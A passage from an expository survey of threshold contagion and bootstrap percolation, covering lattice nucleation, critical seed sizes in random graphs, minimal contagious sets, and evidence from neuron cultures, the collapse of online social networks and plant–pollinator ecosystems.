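On a square grid everyone has four neighbours, as in the messaging population. If the threshold also stays at two, only the arrangement of the links differs. An infinite grid then has no tipping seed, because any positive density of random seeds eventually activates every node.

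Activity spreads from rare nuclei. A node beside a fully active rectangle already has one active neighbour. If the row along that side contains a seed, the nodes next to the seed have two active neighbours, so they activate. The nodes next to them then activate in turn, until the row is full and the rectangle is one row larger. A small rectangle usually stops growing because the rows around it contain no seed. Once its sides are much longer than 1/f, where f is the seed fraction, the next row nearly always contains a seed, and the rectangle keeps growing until it covers the grid.

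Holroyd (2002), in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation*, calculated how rare these nuclei are. The chance that one forms at a given place is roughly $e^{-\pi^2/(9f)}$ for small f. A grid of L by L nodes offers about L² places, so it can expect to contain a nucleus when f exceeds

$$f_c(L) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{18\ln L}.$$

Holroyd proved that the constant is exactly π²/18, about 0.548, in the limit of large L. The seed fraction needed to tip the grid falls to zero as the grid grows, but only as 1/ln L. A grid of any practical size therefore tips suddenly, at a seed fraction that depends on its size. On a cubic lattice with a threshold of three, the decline is even slower because ln ln L replaces ln L.

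Simulations had suggested a very different constant. Holroyd cites an estimate of 0.245 ± 0.015 from grids of up to 28,800 by 28,800 nodes. In *Slow Convergence in Bootstrap Percolation*, Gravner and Holroyd (2007) explained why the error was so large. They proved that $f_c \ln L$ lies below its limit by at least a constant divided by √(ln L). Halving this minimum gap requires raising L to the fourth power. The grid goes from almost never tipping to almost always tipping over a range of seed fractions much narrower than the gap, so simulations reproducibly showed a sharp transition far from the limit.

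For a variant of the rule, in which a node needs one active neighbour horizontally and one vertically, their explicit bounds put the product more than 1 percent below its limit even when L is $10^{3000}$. On a grid of a million nodes with the ordinary rule, Holroyd's formula gives a tipping seed of 7.9 percent, while a fit to simulations that Gravner and Holroyd quote gives 3.5 percent and is more accurate at that size. Both values are below the random network's 11.1 percent, so the grid tips more easily.

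Hartarsky and Teixeira (2024), in *Locality approach to the bootstrap percolation paradox*, recount how proofs repeatedly overturned predictions from simulations in this field. They got numerics to agree with theory by using a simplified process in which a single rectangle grows and never merges with another. For a closely related rule, where a node activates when it is the last inactive corner of a small square, they had proved that the simplification hardly changes the answer. The simplified process needs no random trials, so they could compute probabilities as small as $10^{-200000}$. Fitting the last four data points gave 3.290 for a constant whose exact value is π²/3, or about 3.28987. Using the last point alone would have given 3.259. They say an earlier group using the same algorithm failed partly because it assumed a pure power law, when a logarithmic factor can look like a slightly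 different power.

The jump on a finite grid is also more extreme than on a random graph. *Explosive appearance of cores and bootstrap percolation on lattices* (Hartarsky and Lichev, 2026) proves that when seeds are added one at a time in random order to a grid whose edges wrap around, a single seed typically takes the active share from almost nothing to 100 percent. Just before that seed is added, nearly all the active nodes are themselves seeds. In the messaging population, by contrast, a third of the people have joined before the jump, after a steep rise that has no equivalent on the grid.

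Their proof also covers rules with large neighbourhoods, provided the threshold is the lowest at which no finite group of seeds can activate the whole infinite grid. The result can fail for other rules. For example, if each node's neighbours are the four diagonal ones and the threshold is two, a grid with an even side splits into two separate halves, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. One half is then already active when the decisive seed is added.

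### From short links to long ones

Real spatial networks lie between a grid and a random graph. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems*, placed a million nodes on a square, gave them ten links each on average, and varied the typical link length. They then removed nodes at random and pruned the network to its 5-core.

When links were typically shorter than six grid spacings, the core's giant component shrank continuously to zero. Just above six, it vanished abruptly when a hole opened somewhere and spread across the network. When links were about as long as the system is wide, the network behaved like a random graph, and the giant component's size followed a square-root law as it approached the jump. Networks with links of about six spacings were the most fragile, collapsing after losing 28 percent of their nodes, compared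 with 32 percent for a random graph.

At intermediate link lengths, they found that a network can survive random losses and still collapse if someone removes all the nodes within a small circle. The critical radius depends on the mean degree and the link length but not on the size of the network, so a larger network is no safer. On a random graph away from the transition, removing a fixed number of nodes could not cause collapse, because the damage would be scattered among nodes with more support than they need.

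Shi, Li and Deng (2026), in *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions*, dispute part of this picture. They used a triangular lattice in which each node can link to any other within a fixed range, and kept each possible link with the same probability. With k = 6, the core appeared continuously when each node had 60 possible neighbours and with a jump when each had 126. They found no hybrid transition at any finite range. With k = 3 and a range of 64 spacings, small systems showed a square-root approach, but it faded as the system grew.

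The two studies differ on what happens when the link length stays fixed and the network keeps growing. Shi and colleagues have the stronger case, because they varied the system size to test this and because nucleation predicts their result. In a large enough system, a fatal hole will form somewhere before the whole system reaches the point where the square root would appear. Shi and colleagues also found that the transition point drifts as 1/ln L, as in Holroyd's formula. Xue and colleagues' description still holds for a network of fixed size, which will look like a random graph if its links span most of the system.

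### Loops and groups

Many researchers attribute sudden transitions to group influence. *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and lists abrupt transitions among the behaviours that are absent, or much more constrained, when influence passes only between pairs. Threshold rules already produce jumps on ordinary networks of pairs, so groups are not necessary for a jump, but it remains to be asked whether they are sufficient.

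In *Loops, not groups*, Keating and Hébert-Dufresne (2025) tested this on random networks built from single links and triangles. An active node gets one chance to activate each neighbour and succeeds with probability T. A second exposure inside a triangle is more likely to succeed. In their examples it counts as ten ordinary attempts, so when T is 10 percent, the second exposure has a 65 percent chance of success.

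The second exposure can arise in two ways. One member of the triangle may activate another, and both then try to activate the third. Or activity may reach two members separately, through chains of transmission from outside the triangle. When Keating and Hébert-Dufresne strengthened only the first kind of exposure, cascades became larger and more frequent, but their size still grew continuously with T. When they strengthened only the second kind, the size jumped. The probability that a single starting node sets off a large cascade rose continuously in every case.

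Two chains that begin at the same node can meet again only through a loop. A random network has few short loops but many long ones, so such meetings are rare until the cascade covers a fixed share of the network. They then become common, and each one makes further activations easier. Triangles provide reinforcement from the first step, so they raise the rate of spread without making it depend on the cascade's size.

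The same reasoning explains the jump in bootstrap percolation, where many scattered seeds provide independent chains from the start. It also suggests the common explanation is incomplete, because earlier models of group influence generally strengthened both kinds of exposure together. The result covers groups of three in randomly wired networks, and larger or overlapping groups could behave differently.

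### Recovery

All the rules so far are irreversible. Beji, Arfaoui and BenMiled (2026), in *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks*, let nodes recover and be infected again. At each step, every infected node tries to infect each neighbour and succeeds with a fixed probability. A susceptible node becomes infected if at least a fraction θ of its neighbours succeed in that step, and it recovers after a fixed number of steps. They ran more than 180,000 simulations on two networks of 50,000 nodes with a mean degree of 100, one an Erdős–Rényi graph and the other with hubs. Each run started with 1 percent of the nodes infected, and they recorded whether the infection died out.

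The boundary between survival and extinction was sharp. Raising θ by 0.005 to 0.008 increased the chance of extinction from 10 to 90 percent. For a node with 100 neighbours, this raises the threshold by less than one neighbour. The threshold mattered more than the transmission probability, which mattered more than the duration of infection.

A sharp boundary like this does not show that the level of infection jumps. The simulations recorded only whether the infection survived or died out, and in a large network the chance of survival can change abruptly even if the level of surviving infection falls smoothly to zero. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring the share infected just inside the boundary.

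The boundary also depends on the fraction of nodes infected at the start. Suppose θ is 0.2, each attempt succeeds half the time, and infections last four steps. With 1 percent infected, a typical node receives one successful attempt every two steps but needs 20 in a single step, so the infection dies out. If 80 percent were already infected, at staggered times, a susceptible node would receive about 40 successful attempts per step, and the infection would persist. The rule therefore allows two lasting outcomes, and a seed of 1 percent leads to only one of them. Beji and colleagues note that the boundary would move with the seed, but leave tests for hysteresis to later work.

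### A jump that turned out to be continuous

Hartarsky and Teixeira name explosive percolation as the other prime example of misleading simulations. It concerns ordinary connectivity, with no activation thresholds. Links are added to an empty network one at a time, and at each step a rule chooses between two random candidates. The product rule multiplies the sizes of the two clusters each link would join and picks the link with the smaller product. This delays the giant component, which grows extremely fast once it appears. In 2009 Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer reported simulations in which the largest cluster went from at most √n nodes to at least half of all n nodes within $2n^{2/3}$ added links. They conjectured that the transition was a true jump.

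Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, analysed a similar rule and concluded that the giant component grows from zero as a power of the distance from the transition, with an exponent of about 0.0555. If the constant factor is taken to be 1, a network one part in a million past its transition would already have 46 percent of its nodes in the giant component. The share would be as low as 10 percent only within one part in $10^{18}$ of the transition, which is too close for any simulation to distinguish this growth from a jump.

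Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, then proved that no rule of this type produces a jump if each step chooses among a fixed number of random nodes. Shortly before a jump, a fixed share of all nodes would have to be in clusters that are large but not yet giant. Suppose these clusters have about k nodes each. Such a rule must soon join them, so a giant component appears within a number of steps proportional to n/k. In that time, each cluster has a fair chance of not merging, so a fixed share of the nodes is still in clusters of about k nodes when the giant component appears.

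The same holds for every cluster size that ever had a stockpile. The shares left over at the transition cannot add up to more than one, so only a limited number of sizes can have had a stockpile. But a jump would require stockpiles of ever larger clusters as the transition approached.

Riordan and Warnke's theorem covers rules that depend on everything that has happened so far, provided each step draws its nodes uniformly from the whole network. In *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes*, Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) proved that real jumps occur in a class of processes that link a random node to one drawn from a restricted set. Riordan and Warnke's theorem concerns only connected clusters, so it does not contradict the jump that Pittel, Spencer and Wormald proved for k-cores.

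## How few seeds can flip a whole network

The messaging population tips when one ninth of its members are seeds, or about 111,000 people in a million. If each person had about 100 contacts instead of four, and still needed only two of them, roughly 50 seeds would be enough.

Janson and colleagues proved the general result for Erdős–Rényi graphs. For n nodes, mean degree c and a threshold r of two or more, the critical number of random seeds is

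$$a_c = \left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)\big((r-1)!\big)^{1/(r-1)}\,\frac{n}{c^{\,r/(r-1)}}.$$

For r = 2 this is n/(2c²). In a network with a million nodes and a mean degree of 100, that is 50 seeds for r = 2 and about 940 for r = 3.

The theorem describes ever larger graphs whose mean degree grows without limit, but more slowly than $n^{1-1/r}$. For r = 2 that upper limit is √n, or 1,000 for a million nodes, so a mean degree of 100 fits reasonably well. If the seed is clearly below the critical number, the final active set is at most r/(r − 1) times as large as the seed, or twice as large for r = 2. In the example, 25 seeds lead to about 29 active nodes, 40 seeds to about 55, and 45 seeds to about 68. A seed clearly above the critical number activates practically every node. At a mean degree of 100 it activates all of them, because a graph of this size almost certainly has no node with fewer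 than two neighbours.

### The bottleneck

The number 50 comes from the procedure that handles active nodes one at a time, each giving a mark to all its neighbours. After t nodes have given out their marks, an inactive node has two marks with probability of about (ct/n)²/2. In the example, about t²/200 nodes have therefore activated. Starting from a seeds, the number of active nodes still waiting their turn is

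$$a + \frac{t^2}{200} - t.$$

This queue shrinks at first, because hardly any node has two marks yet. It is shortest at t = 100, when its length is a − 50. With fewer than 50 seeds, the queue runs out before it can start growing again.

By then the first 100 nodes have given out 10,000 marks, so about 1 percent of the network's nodes are critical, with one mark each. The next node in the queue has 100 neighbours, and on average one of them is critical, so the branching number has reached one, and it keeps rising from here.

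Growth past the bottleneck is extremely fast because new activations rise with the square of the number of nodes already active. Starting from 100 seeds, about 600 nodes are active after four rounds, 1,800 after five, 15,000 after six and 440,000 after seven, and the eighth round activates the rest.

These results depend on the count rule. If nodes instead need at least half of their neighbours to be active, a typical node in a network with mean degree 100 needs 50 active neighbours, so 50 seeds in a million nodes achieve nothing. The self-consistency equation gives a tipping seed of nearly 40 percent of all nodes in this case. Holmgren, Juškevičius and Kettle (2017), in *Majority bootstrap percolation on G(n,p)*, established sharp bounds on the critical seed for this majority rule, a question that Janson and colleagues had left open.

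### Fixed shares and vanishing shares

The requirement of 50 nodes is consistent with earlier sections, which gave tipping seeds as fixed shares of the network, because n/(2c²) is also a fixed share of n as long as the mean degree c stays the same. A network of two million nodes with a mean degree of 100 needs about 100 seeds.

The next table compares the formula with the exact solution of the self-consistency equation for r = 2.

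| Mean degree | Tipping seed | Seeds per million nodes | n/(2c²) for a million nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.4% | 24,200 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 0.54% | 5,410 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 0.13% | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 50 | 50 |

The formula assumes that only a tiny share of the network is active at the bottleneck. This assumption is less accurate for sparse graphs, and there is no jump when the mean degree is three or below.

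The share of nodes needed as seeds shrinks towards zero only if the mean degree increases as the network grows. Suppose the mean degree grows as the cube root of n, so that it is 100 for a million nodes and 1,000 for a billion. The number of seeds needed then rises only tenfold, from about 50 to about 500, while the number of nodes rises a thousandfold. The share falls here because every node has many neighbours, whereas in scale-free networks a few hubs are enough to lower it.

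When the mean degree is comparable to √n, the formula gives a number close to one and is no longer meaningful. Janson and colleagues showed that any fixed number of seeds of two or more then has some chance of activating everyone and some chance of failing. The first few activations determine the outcome. When the mean degree is far above √n, any two nodes are enough to activate everyone. In a network of a million nodes with a mean degree of 10,000, two nodes have about 100 neighbours in common, and all of these activate in the first round.

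### How far the tipping point varies

Suppose someone adds random seeds one at a time until the network tips. Janson and colleagues proved that the number needed approximately follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a_c/(r-1)}$, which is about seven seeds in the example. Under their limiting formula, 50 seeds have a roughly even chance of tipping the network, and 65 seeds have a 98 percent chance.

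With numbers this small, the formula somewhat underestimates the seeds needed. It uses only the queue's length at the narrowest point of the bottleneck, but the queue can also run out shortly before or after that point. Allowing for this raises the number of seeds needed for even odds to about 55.

If seeds are added one at a time, a single seed still tips the network in any one run, raising the number of active nodes from about 100 to 1,000,000.

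At a constant mean degree, the tipping point varies much less in relation to its size. Take the graph with mean degree five and a threshold of three, which tips at 13.7 percent. The formula from Janson and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 0.38√n nodes:

| Nodes | Standard deviation, nodes | Standard deviation, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 38 | 0.38 |
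| 1,000,000 | 380 | 0.04 |

Random links alone are enough to cause this variation, since the theorem gives the same result if someone picks the seeds before the network exists. So even a person who knows the seeds and the model that produced the network can't say exactly where it will tip.

K-core pruning has no seeds, so all of its variation comes from the links. In simulations by Zhu and Chen, the number of links per node at which the core appeared varied between samples by an amount proportional to $N^{-1/2}$, where N is the number of nodes. The average over samples was slightly below the theoretical value, but this gap shrank faster, as $N^{-2/3}$. For large networks, the theory therefore predicts the average over many samples better than it predicts any single network. The variation in the size of the jump shrank more slowly, as $N^{-1/3}$. Making a network 100 times as large thus reduces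 the variation in where the core appears by a factor of ten, and the variation in the size of the jump by a factor of about five.

These figures apply to networks wired at random. The degrees alone are a much weaker guide to how far activation spreads in other networks. In a population divided into closed groups of five, where everyone knows only the other four members, each person has four contacts, as in the messaging population. With 12 percent as seeds and a threshold of two, only 18 percent end up active, because a group needs two seeds of its own to activate. A randomly wired population with the same degrees would activate almost completely.

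Adding a little regular structure to a random network can make it easier to tip. Turova and Vallier (2015), in *Bootstrap percolation on a graph with random and local connections*, placed the nodes of an Erdős–Rényi graph on a ring and linked each one to the next. The critical seed scaled with n and p as before, but the range over which the outcome was uncertain narrowed. Some combinations of seed size and link probability tipped the network only with the ring links.

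### Choosing the seeds

Choosing seeds at random is inefficient because many of them don't help activate any other node. A contagious set is a set of seeds that activates the entire network, and the smallest such set is the best choice a planner who knew every link could make.

On a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 nodes with a threshold of two, the minimum number of seeds that can activate every node is 1,000, or 0.1 percent of the nodes. Seeding one diagonal is enough, because every node next to the diagonal touches two seeds, and activity then spreads outwards to the corners. Fewer seeds can't work, which can be shown by treating each node as a unit square and measuring the perimeter of the active region. A node that activates covers at least two existing edges and adds at most two new ones, so the perimeter never grows. The full grid has a perimeter of 4,000 and each seed contributes at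 most four, so at least 1,000 seeds are needed.

The closed groups of five are at the other extreme. Each group needs two seeds, so the smallest contagious set is 40 percent of the population. According to *Contagious Sets in Random Graphs* (Feige, Krivelevich and Reichman, 2016), no network in which everyone has d neighbours needs more than 2/(d + 1) of its nodes as seeds when r = 2. For d = 4 that is exactly 40 percent.

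The randomly wired messaging population lies in between. In *Minimal contagious sets in random regular graphs*, Guggiola and Semerjian (2014) estimated the size of its smallest contagious set with the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics. The method is not rigorous, but mathematicians have confirmed many of its predictions for other problems. Guggiola and Semerjian also tried a greedy algorithm on graphs of 10,000 nodes, at each step adding the seed that most enlarges the final active set.

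| Neighbours | Threshold | Random seeds | Greedy choice | Smallest contagious set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 25.0% | 25% |
| **4** | **2** | **11.1%** | **7.0%** | **4.6%** |
| 4 | 3 | 66.7% | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 75% | 48.2% | 37.8% |

In a messaging population of one million, this means about 111,000 random seeds, 70,000 greedy ones or 46,000 ideal ones. The last figure is a prediction and may be slightly too low, because Guggiola and Semerjian expect each level of approximation to give a lower bound on the true value. Two successive levels gave 4.628 and 4.633 percent.

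Other mathematicians had already proved the 25 percent in the first row. It equals a lower limit that applies to every network with d neighbours per node and a threshold above d/2. The limit follows from the count of links between active and inactive nodes that Morris used. Each activation lowers the count by at least 2r − d, and the seeds must supply enough links to last until everyone is active, which requires a share of at least

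$$\frac{2r-d}{2r}.$$

The predicted minimum for four neighbours and a threshold of three also equals this limit. For four neighbours and a threshold of two, the limit is zero and gives no information.

A contagious set smaller than the tipping seed is consistent with the theory of random seeds. Some sets of, say, 8 percent of the messaging population activate everyone, but their share of all sets that size shrinks exponentially as the population grows, so drawing seeds at random from a large population would almost never produce one.

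Small contagious sets also take a long time to activate the whole network. Guggiola and Semerjian calculated how many seeds the messaging population would need for everyone to be active by a deadline.

| Rounds allowed | Smallest seed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 36.4% |
| 3 | 18.2% |
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 8.9% |
| 30 | 5.9% |
| no limit | 4.6% |

With unlimited time, randomly chosen seeds can activate the whole network if they make up 11.1 percent of its nodes. With a deadline of five rounds, even the best possible seed set must be larger than that. In one run on 80,000 nodes, greedily chosen seeds took 367 rounds to activate the whole network.

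### Denser random graphs

Feige and colleagues studied the smallest contagious set in Erdős–Rényi graphs with a growing mean degree, the same setting as the 50-seed example. They proved that it is of order

$$\frac{n}{c^{\,r/(r-1)}\log c}.$$

Choosing the seeds well therefore reduces their number by a factor of order log c compared with random seeds. This reduction is small compared with the effect of the mean degree, which enters as c² for r = 2.

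Their algorithm for r = 2 uses critical clusters. It starts with a small active set and finds the nodes that have an active neighbour. If several of these nodes are connected to one another, one extra seed activates the whole group. The algorithm seeds the largest groups first, then repeats the search around the newly active nodes. The active set roughly doubles each time, until it is large enough to spread through the network without more seeds.

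Feige and colleagues counted links to show that no choice of seed can do much better. Every node that activates has at least two links to nodes that were active before it, so if a very small seed spreads, the active nodes soon have almost twice as many links among them as there are nodes. A random graph of this kind almost certainly contains no such group of about n/(3c²) nodes.

The constants in these proofs are too loose to settle the 50-seed example. The proofs show only that the smallest contagious set has between 3 and 196 nodes, and 196 is more than are needed when seeds are chosen at random.

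In still denser graphs, two well-chosen seeds can activate every node. Feige and colleagues found that such a pair typically exists once the mean degree exceeds some constant times √(n/log n), but that two random seeds work reliably only when the mean degree is well above √n. The UBC seminar abstract *Thresholds for contagious sets in random graphs*, on joint work with Omer Angel, announces the sharp threshold for a contagious set of only r nodes to exist.

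### How hard the best seeds are to find

Finding the smallest contagious set is NP-hard if nodes can have any thresholds. Suppose every node activates only once all its neighbours are active. Two linked non-seeds would then block each other forever, so the seeds must include at least one end of every link. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Even approximating the minimum is hard. Feige and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of $2^{(\log n)^{1-\delta}}$ of the minimum, for any δ between zero and one. This factor grows faster than any power of log n. The proof assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm, one that runs in time n raised to a power of log n.

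Worst-case results like these are a poor guide to typical networks. On most sparse random graphs in the range that Feige and colleagues studied, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and comes within a constant factor of the minimum. For the messaging population, the greedy algorithm's 7.0 percent is about 1.5 times the predicted minimum. Guggiola and Semerjian attribute such gaps to the many seed sets where a step-by-step search can get stuck even though much better ones exist. The greedy algorithm reached the minimum only for three neighbours and a threshold of two, where their analysis suggests that these traps disappear.

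## Evidence from neurons, online communities, ecosystems and superconductors

A sudden jump in a real system is weak evidence for a threshold rule, because systems without one can also change suddenly, as water does when it boils. Better evidence would show that each member changes once enough of its neighbours have, and that one change sets off the next.

### Neurons in a dish

A neuron adds up the signals that reach it within a short time and fires once the total crosses a threshold voltage, so a threshold rule is plausible. Breskin, Soriano and colleagues (2010), in *Percolation in living neural networks*, studied how a whole network of neurons responds. They grew about 250,000 rat neurons on a glass slip, sent 20-millisecond electric pulses of 2 to 6 volts through the entire culture, and used a fluorescent dye to see which of some 400 neurons in view fired. They then repeated the measurements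 at several concentrations of CNQX, a drug that weakens the links between neurons by blocking the receptors for excitatory signals.

Without the drug, nearly all the neurons fired together as soon as the voltage was high enough to excite a few sensitive ones. As the drug concentration rose, fewer neurons fired together, and the rest responded separately at lower or higher voltages. Breskin and colleagues measured the size of the giant component by the largest jump in the share of neurons responding. The giant component disappeared at a drug concentration of about 600 nanomolar, or about 1,000 nanomolar in cultures where they had also blocked inhibitory links.

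Their analysis assumed that a single firing input is enough to make a neuron fire, which is ordinary percolation. Cohen, Keselman and colleagues (2010), in *Quorum Percolation in Living Neural Networks*, replaced this with a threshold of r inputs. The voltage supplies a seed fraction f, and the share S that ends up firing satisfies

$$S = f + (1-f)\,P(\text{at least } r \text{ inputs fire}).$$

This is the self-consistency equation again. It needs only one unknown because signals travel one way along each link, so a neuron's inputs fire independently of the neuron itself. The drug weakens every input and therefore raises the number needed:

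$$r = 15\left(1 + \frac{C}{300}\right),$$

where C is the concentration in nanomolar. The threshold is 45 at a concentration of 600 and 65 at 1,000. As it rises, the predicted jump shrinks and then vanishes, much as it does in the messaging population when more people refuse to join.

Cohen and colleagues compared simulations with cultures of three densities, using four experiments for each. The simulated and measured jumps shrank in the same way and vanished at the same threshold. To get this agreement, they adjusted the average and spread of the number of inputs per neuron, as well as the minimum number of links. The fitted average rose in proportion to culture density, as expected if it reflected the real wiring.

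Soriano, Rodríguez Martínez and colleagues (2010), in *Development of input connections in neural cultures*, obtained the figure of 15 by dividing a typical firing threshold of 30 millivolts by an average of 2 millivolts per input, not by measuring it in these cultures. Published values for this figure range from 5 to 30. Their estimate of 60 to 120 excitatory inputs per neuron in hippocampal cultures depends on it, so the true number could be as little as a third of their estimate or as much as twice it.

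Their estimate of the share of excitatory neurons doesn't depend on the figure of 15. By comparing the critical drug levels with and without inhibition, they estimated that share at about 70 percent in hippocampal cultures and 80 percent in cortical ones, close to the roughly 70 and 85 percent found in physiological studies. The agreement supports treating the culture as a network that falls apart as its links weaken. It doesn't test the threshold, because a model in which one input is enough to make a neuron fire gives the same ratio.

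### How much stimulation a culture needs

The two models differ most clearly in the seed needed for ignition. A giant component with a threshold of one fires as soon as any of its members does, whereas a random network with a threshold of 15 needs a fixed share of its neurons to fire first. Tlusty and Eckmann (2009), in *Remarks on Bootstrap Percolation in Metric Networks*, put this share at 10 to 25 percent for cultures without the drug by dividing the threshold by the number of inputs. That shortcut ignores chance differences in how many inputs fire. Solving the equation above gives about 4 percent for neurons with 150 inputs each and about 13 percent for neurons with 60.

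Breskin and colleagues' measurements suggest a much smaller seed. They estimated f by counting the neurons that respond at the same voltage after the drug has disconnected them. The f needed for ignition was inversely proportional to the size of the giant component, as their single-input formula predicts. In samples of about 400 neurons, the fitted slope implies that a fully connected culture ignites when roughly 0.5 percent of its neurons respond directly, compared with 2 percent in samples of about 90. This dependence on sample size suggests that the true value may be too small for these samples to measure.

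Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that loops could explain such a gap. Their equation assumes a tree-like network, but they estimate that their simulated networks contain about 80,000 directed triangles, and loops could lower the seed needed, possibly to zero. Neurons in a flat culture also connect mostly to others nearby, so a small patch could fire first and set off the rest, as on a square grid.

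Tlusty and Eckmann argued that this local route is too improbable. The patch would need 500 to 10,000 neurons, with an unusually large share of them firing at the start. In a culture of 100,000 to a million neurons, such a concentration would almost never arise by chance. They therefore expected the culture to behave like a random graph despite its geometry. Their argument assumes that the seeds are independent and that the culture has only one chance to ignite.

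Neither assumption holds when a culture fires spontaneously. Orlandi and Casademunt (2020), in *Stochastic quorum percolation and noise focusing in neuronal networks*, describe experiments in which bursts begin at a few preferred sites and spread outwards in a front. Their model adds random background signals to the threshold rule, so a neuron fires when signals from other neurons and the background together reach the threshold within about 20 milliseconds. They simulated 8,000 neurons with 185 connections each, arranged in space as in a culture, and compared this network with a randomly rewired one with the same degrees. The spatial network burst at lower rates of background firing than the rewired network, which took much longer to burst at low rates.

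Spatial arrangement also affects the size of bursts in cultured neurons. In experiments described in *Role of connectivity anisotropies in the dynamics of cultured neuronal networks*, ordinary cultures tended to fire as a whole in every burst, while cultures grown in patterns of tracks or squares produced a wider range of burst sizes.

The threshold rule holds in both accounts, which differ only in whether ignition happens everywhere at once or starts in one place. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that a cascade that starts in one place lasts for a time proportional to the width of the system and inversely proportional to the typical link length, which gives a way to tell the two apart. Breskin and colleagues' camera took five frames a second, so ten successive steps of firing could fit between two frames. Recording cultures of different widths at a higher frame rate could settle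 the question.

### Friendster

Friendster, one of the first large social networks, closed in 2011 after its users had left for competing sites. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) analyses a copy of the network that the Internet Archive made just before the closure, with 117 million users and 2.6 billion friendships. In the paper's model, which resembles the engagement game of Bhawalkar and colleagues, a user leaves unless the number of active friends exceeds the cost of staying divided by the benefit that each friend brings. If the site becomes less attractive, the minimum number of active friends, k, rises and the remaining k-core shrinks.

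The archive did not record when people left, so Garcia and colleagues used the volume of Google searches for the site as a substitute for the number of active users. They then raised k by six a month, from 3 at the start of the decline to 67 in June 2010. The predicted number of users accounted for 97 percent of the variation in search volume (R² = 0.972).

This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mainly tests the shape of the curve. Garcia and colleagues chose the starting point and assumed that k rises steadily to its final value. They set that value at 67 because the 67-core contains 10 million users, the number Friendster reportedly still had in June 2010. Nobody measured users' thresholds, and a rise from 3 to 67 would mean that people who had been content with three active friends later left although they still had sixty.

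A smooth decline also has simpler explanations. In 2009 Friendster changed its interface, had technical problems and faced a rapidly growing Facebook. If each of these drove people away independently, and those with few friends tended to go first, the number of users would have fallen smoothly. The model doesn't produce a jump for Friendster either, because its successive cores shrink gradually as k rises.

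Garcia and colleagues' comparison of five sites argues against network structure as the main cause. Friendster would lose 80 percent of its users only at a k above 60, and so would Orkut, another declining site. For the successful sites Facebook and LiveJournal, a k of about 10 would be enough. The failed network was thus the more robust one by this measure, and Garcia and colleagues concluded that structure alone could not explain its collapse. (Their Facebook and Orkut data were partial samples, which can distort the cores.)

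### iWiW

The data on iWiW, once Hungary's leading social network, are much better because they include every user's last login. Török and Kertész (2017), in *Cascading collapse of online social networks*, studied its 4.3 million registered users from 2002 to January 2013. They treated a user's last login as the moment of departure. The number of users leaving each month grew steadily until August 2010, then faster and faster.

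For each departing user, Török and Kertész calculated the share of friends who were still active. The most common share was about 90 percent among users with fewer than 130 friends and 40 to 50 percent among those with more. They concluded that people with few friends mostly left for outside reasons, while well-connected people tended to stay until about half of their friends had gone.

They built this into a simulation of 10,000 users with ten close friends each. Some users leave spontaneously, at a rate that rises steadily as the competitor grows. Others decide to leave when the share of their friends who are still active falls below a personal threshold, drawn at random between 30 and 70 percent, then leave after an average delay of 14.5 days. The simulated decline closely matched the real one. Without the social effect, too few simulated users left after mid-2010.

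The number of friends in this simulation was fitted to the data. Real users had about 220 friends on average, and a version of the simulation with 200 friends fitted less well. Török and Kertész argue that only close friends matter in the decision to leave, which is plausible, but they had no separate data on which friends were close.

The comparison without social influence also assumes that Facebook's pull grew at a constant pace, but Google searches for Facebook in Hungary accelerated in late 2010, just when departures from iWiW did. If Facebook's pull accelerated in the same way, it might explain the extra departures without any influence between friends.

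The share of active friends also doesn't reveal a threshold by itself. Suppose everyone leaves independently. Someone who leaves when 45 percent of all users remain will have about 45 percent of their friends left, because friends are a sample of the users. If people with few friends tend to leave early and people with many tend to leave late, the distribution of this share will peak near 90 percent for the first group and near 45 percent for the second. iWiW users did leave in roughly this order. *The role of geography in the complex diffusion of innovations* (2018) cites earlier work on the same data in which users at the centre of the network left after those on its periphery.

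A stricter test would compare each person who left with similar people who had not left by that date. If friends influence one another, those who left should have lost more of their friends than those who stayed. This test could still mislead, because friends often have similar tastes and hear about a competitor at the same time.

Török and Kertész's second sign of a cascade is that users increasingly left within a week after their friends did. The average number of friends who had left in the week before a user's own departure was about 0.2 in the site's best years, then rose faster and faster as the fitted collapse date of February 2013 approached. However, the data end on 23 January 2013. People who were still using the site had their last recorded login shortly before then, so they appear to have left together. Unless the analysis excludes them, part of the final surge is an artefact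 of the cutoff.

### Plants and pollinators

*The k-core as a predictor of structural collapse in mutualistic ecosystems* (Morone, Del Ferraro and Makse, 2019) applies the k-core to ecological communities in which species benefit one another, as plants and their pollinators do. In its equations, a species benefits from abundant partners, but the benefit levels off. If one approximates this curve by a step, a species survives only when it has enough surviving partners, so the survivors form a k-core. Weaker interactions raise the number of partners a species needs. When that number exceeds the k of the innermost core, the whole community collapses.

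The step is a strong simplification, because a real species can decline gradually and drag its partners down with it. For example, suppose that all species have the same number of partners, and that each grows at a rate per head of

$$\frac{4S}{12+S} - 1 - x,$$

where x is its own abundance and S is the total abundance of its partners. Setting this to zero shows that the community can persist only if each species has at least 12 partners. If a step at S = 12 replaces the curve, so that the benefit is either zero or four, then four partners are enough. A community with eight partners per species would look safe under the step rule but die out under the original equation.

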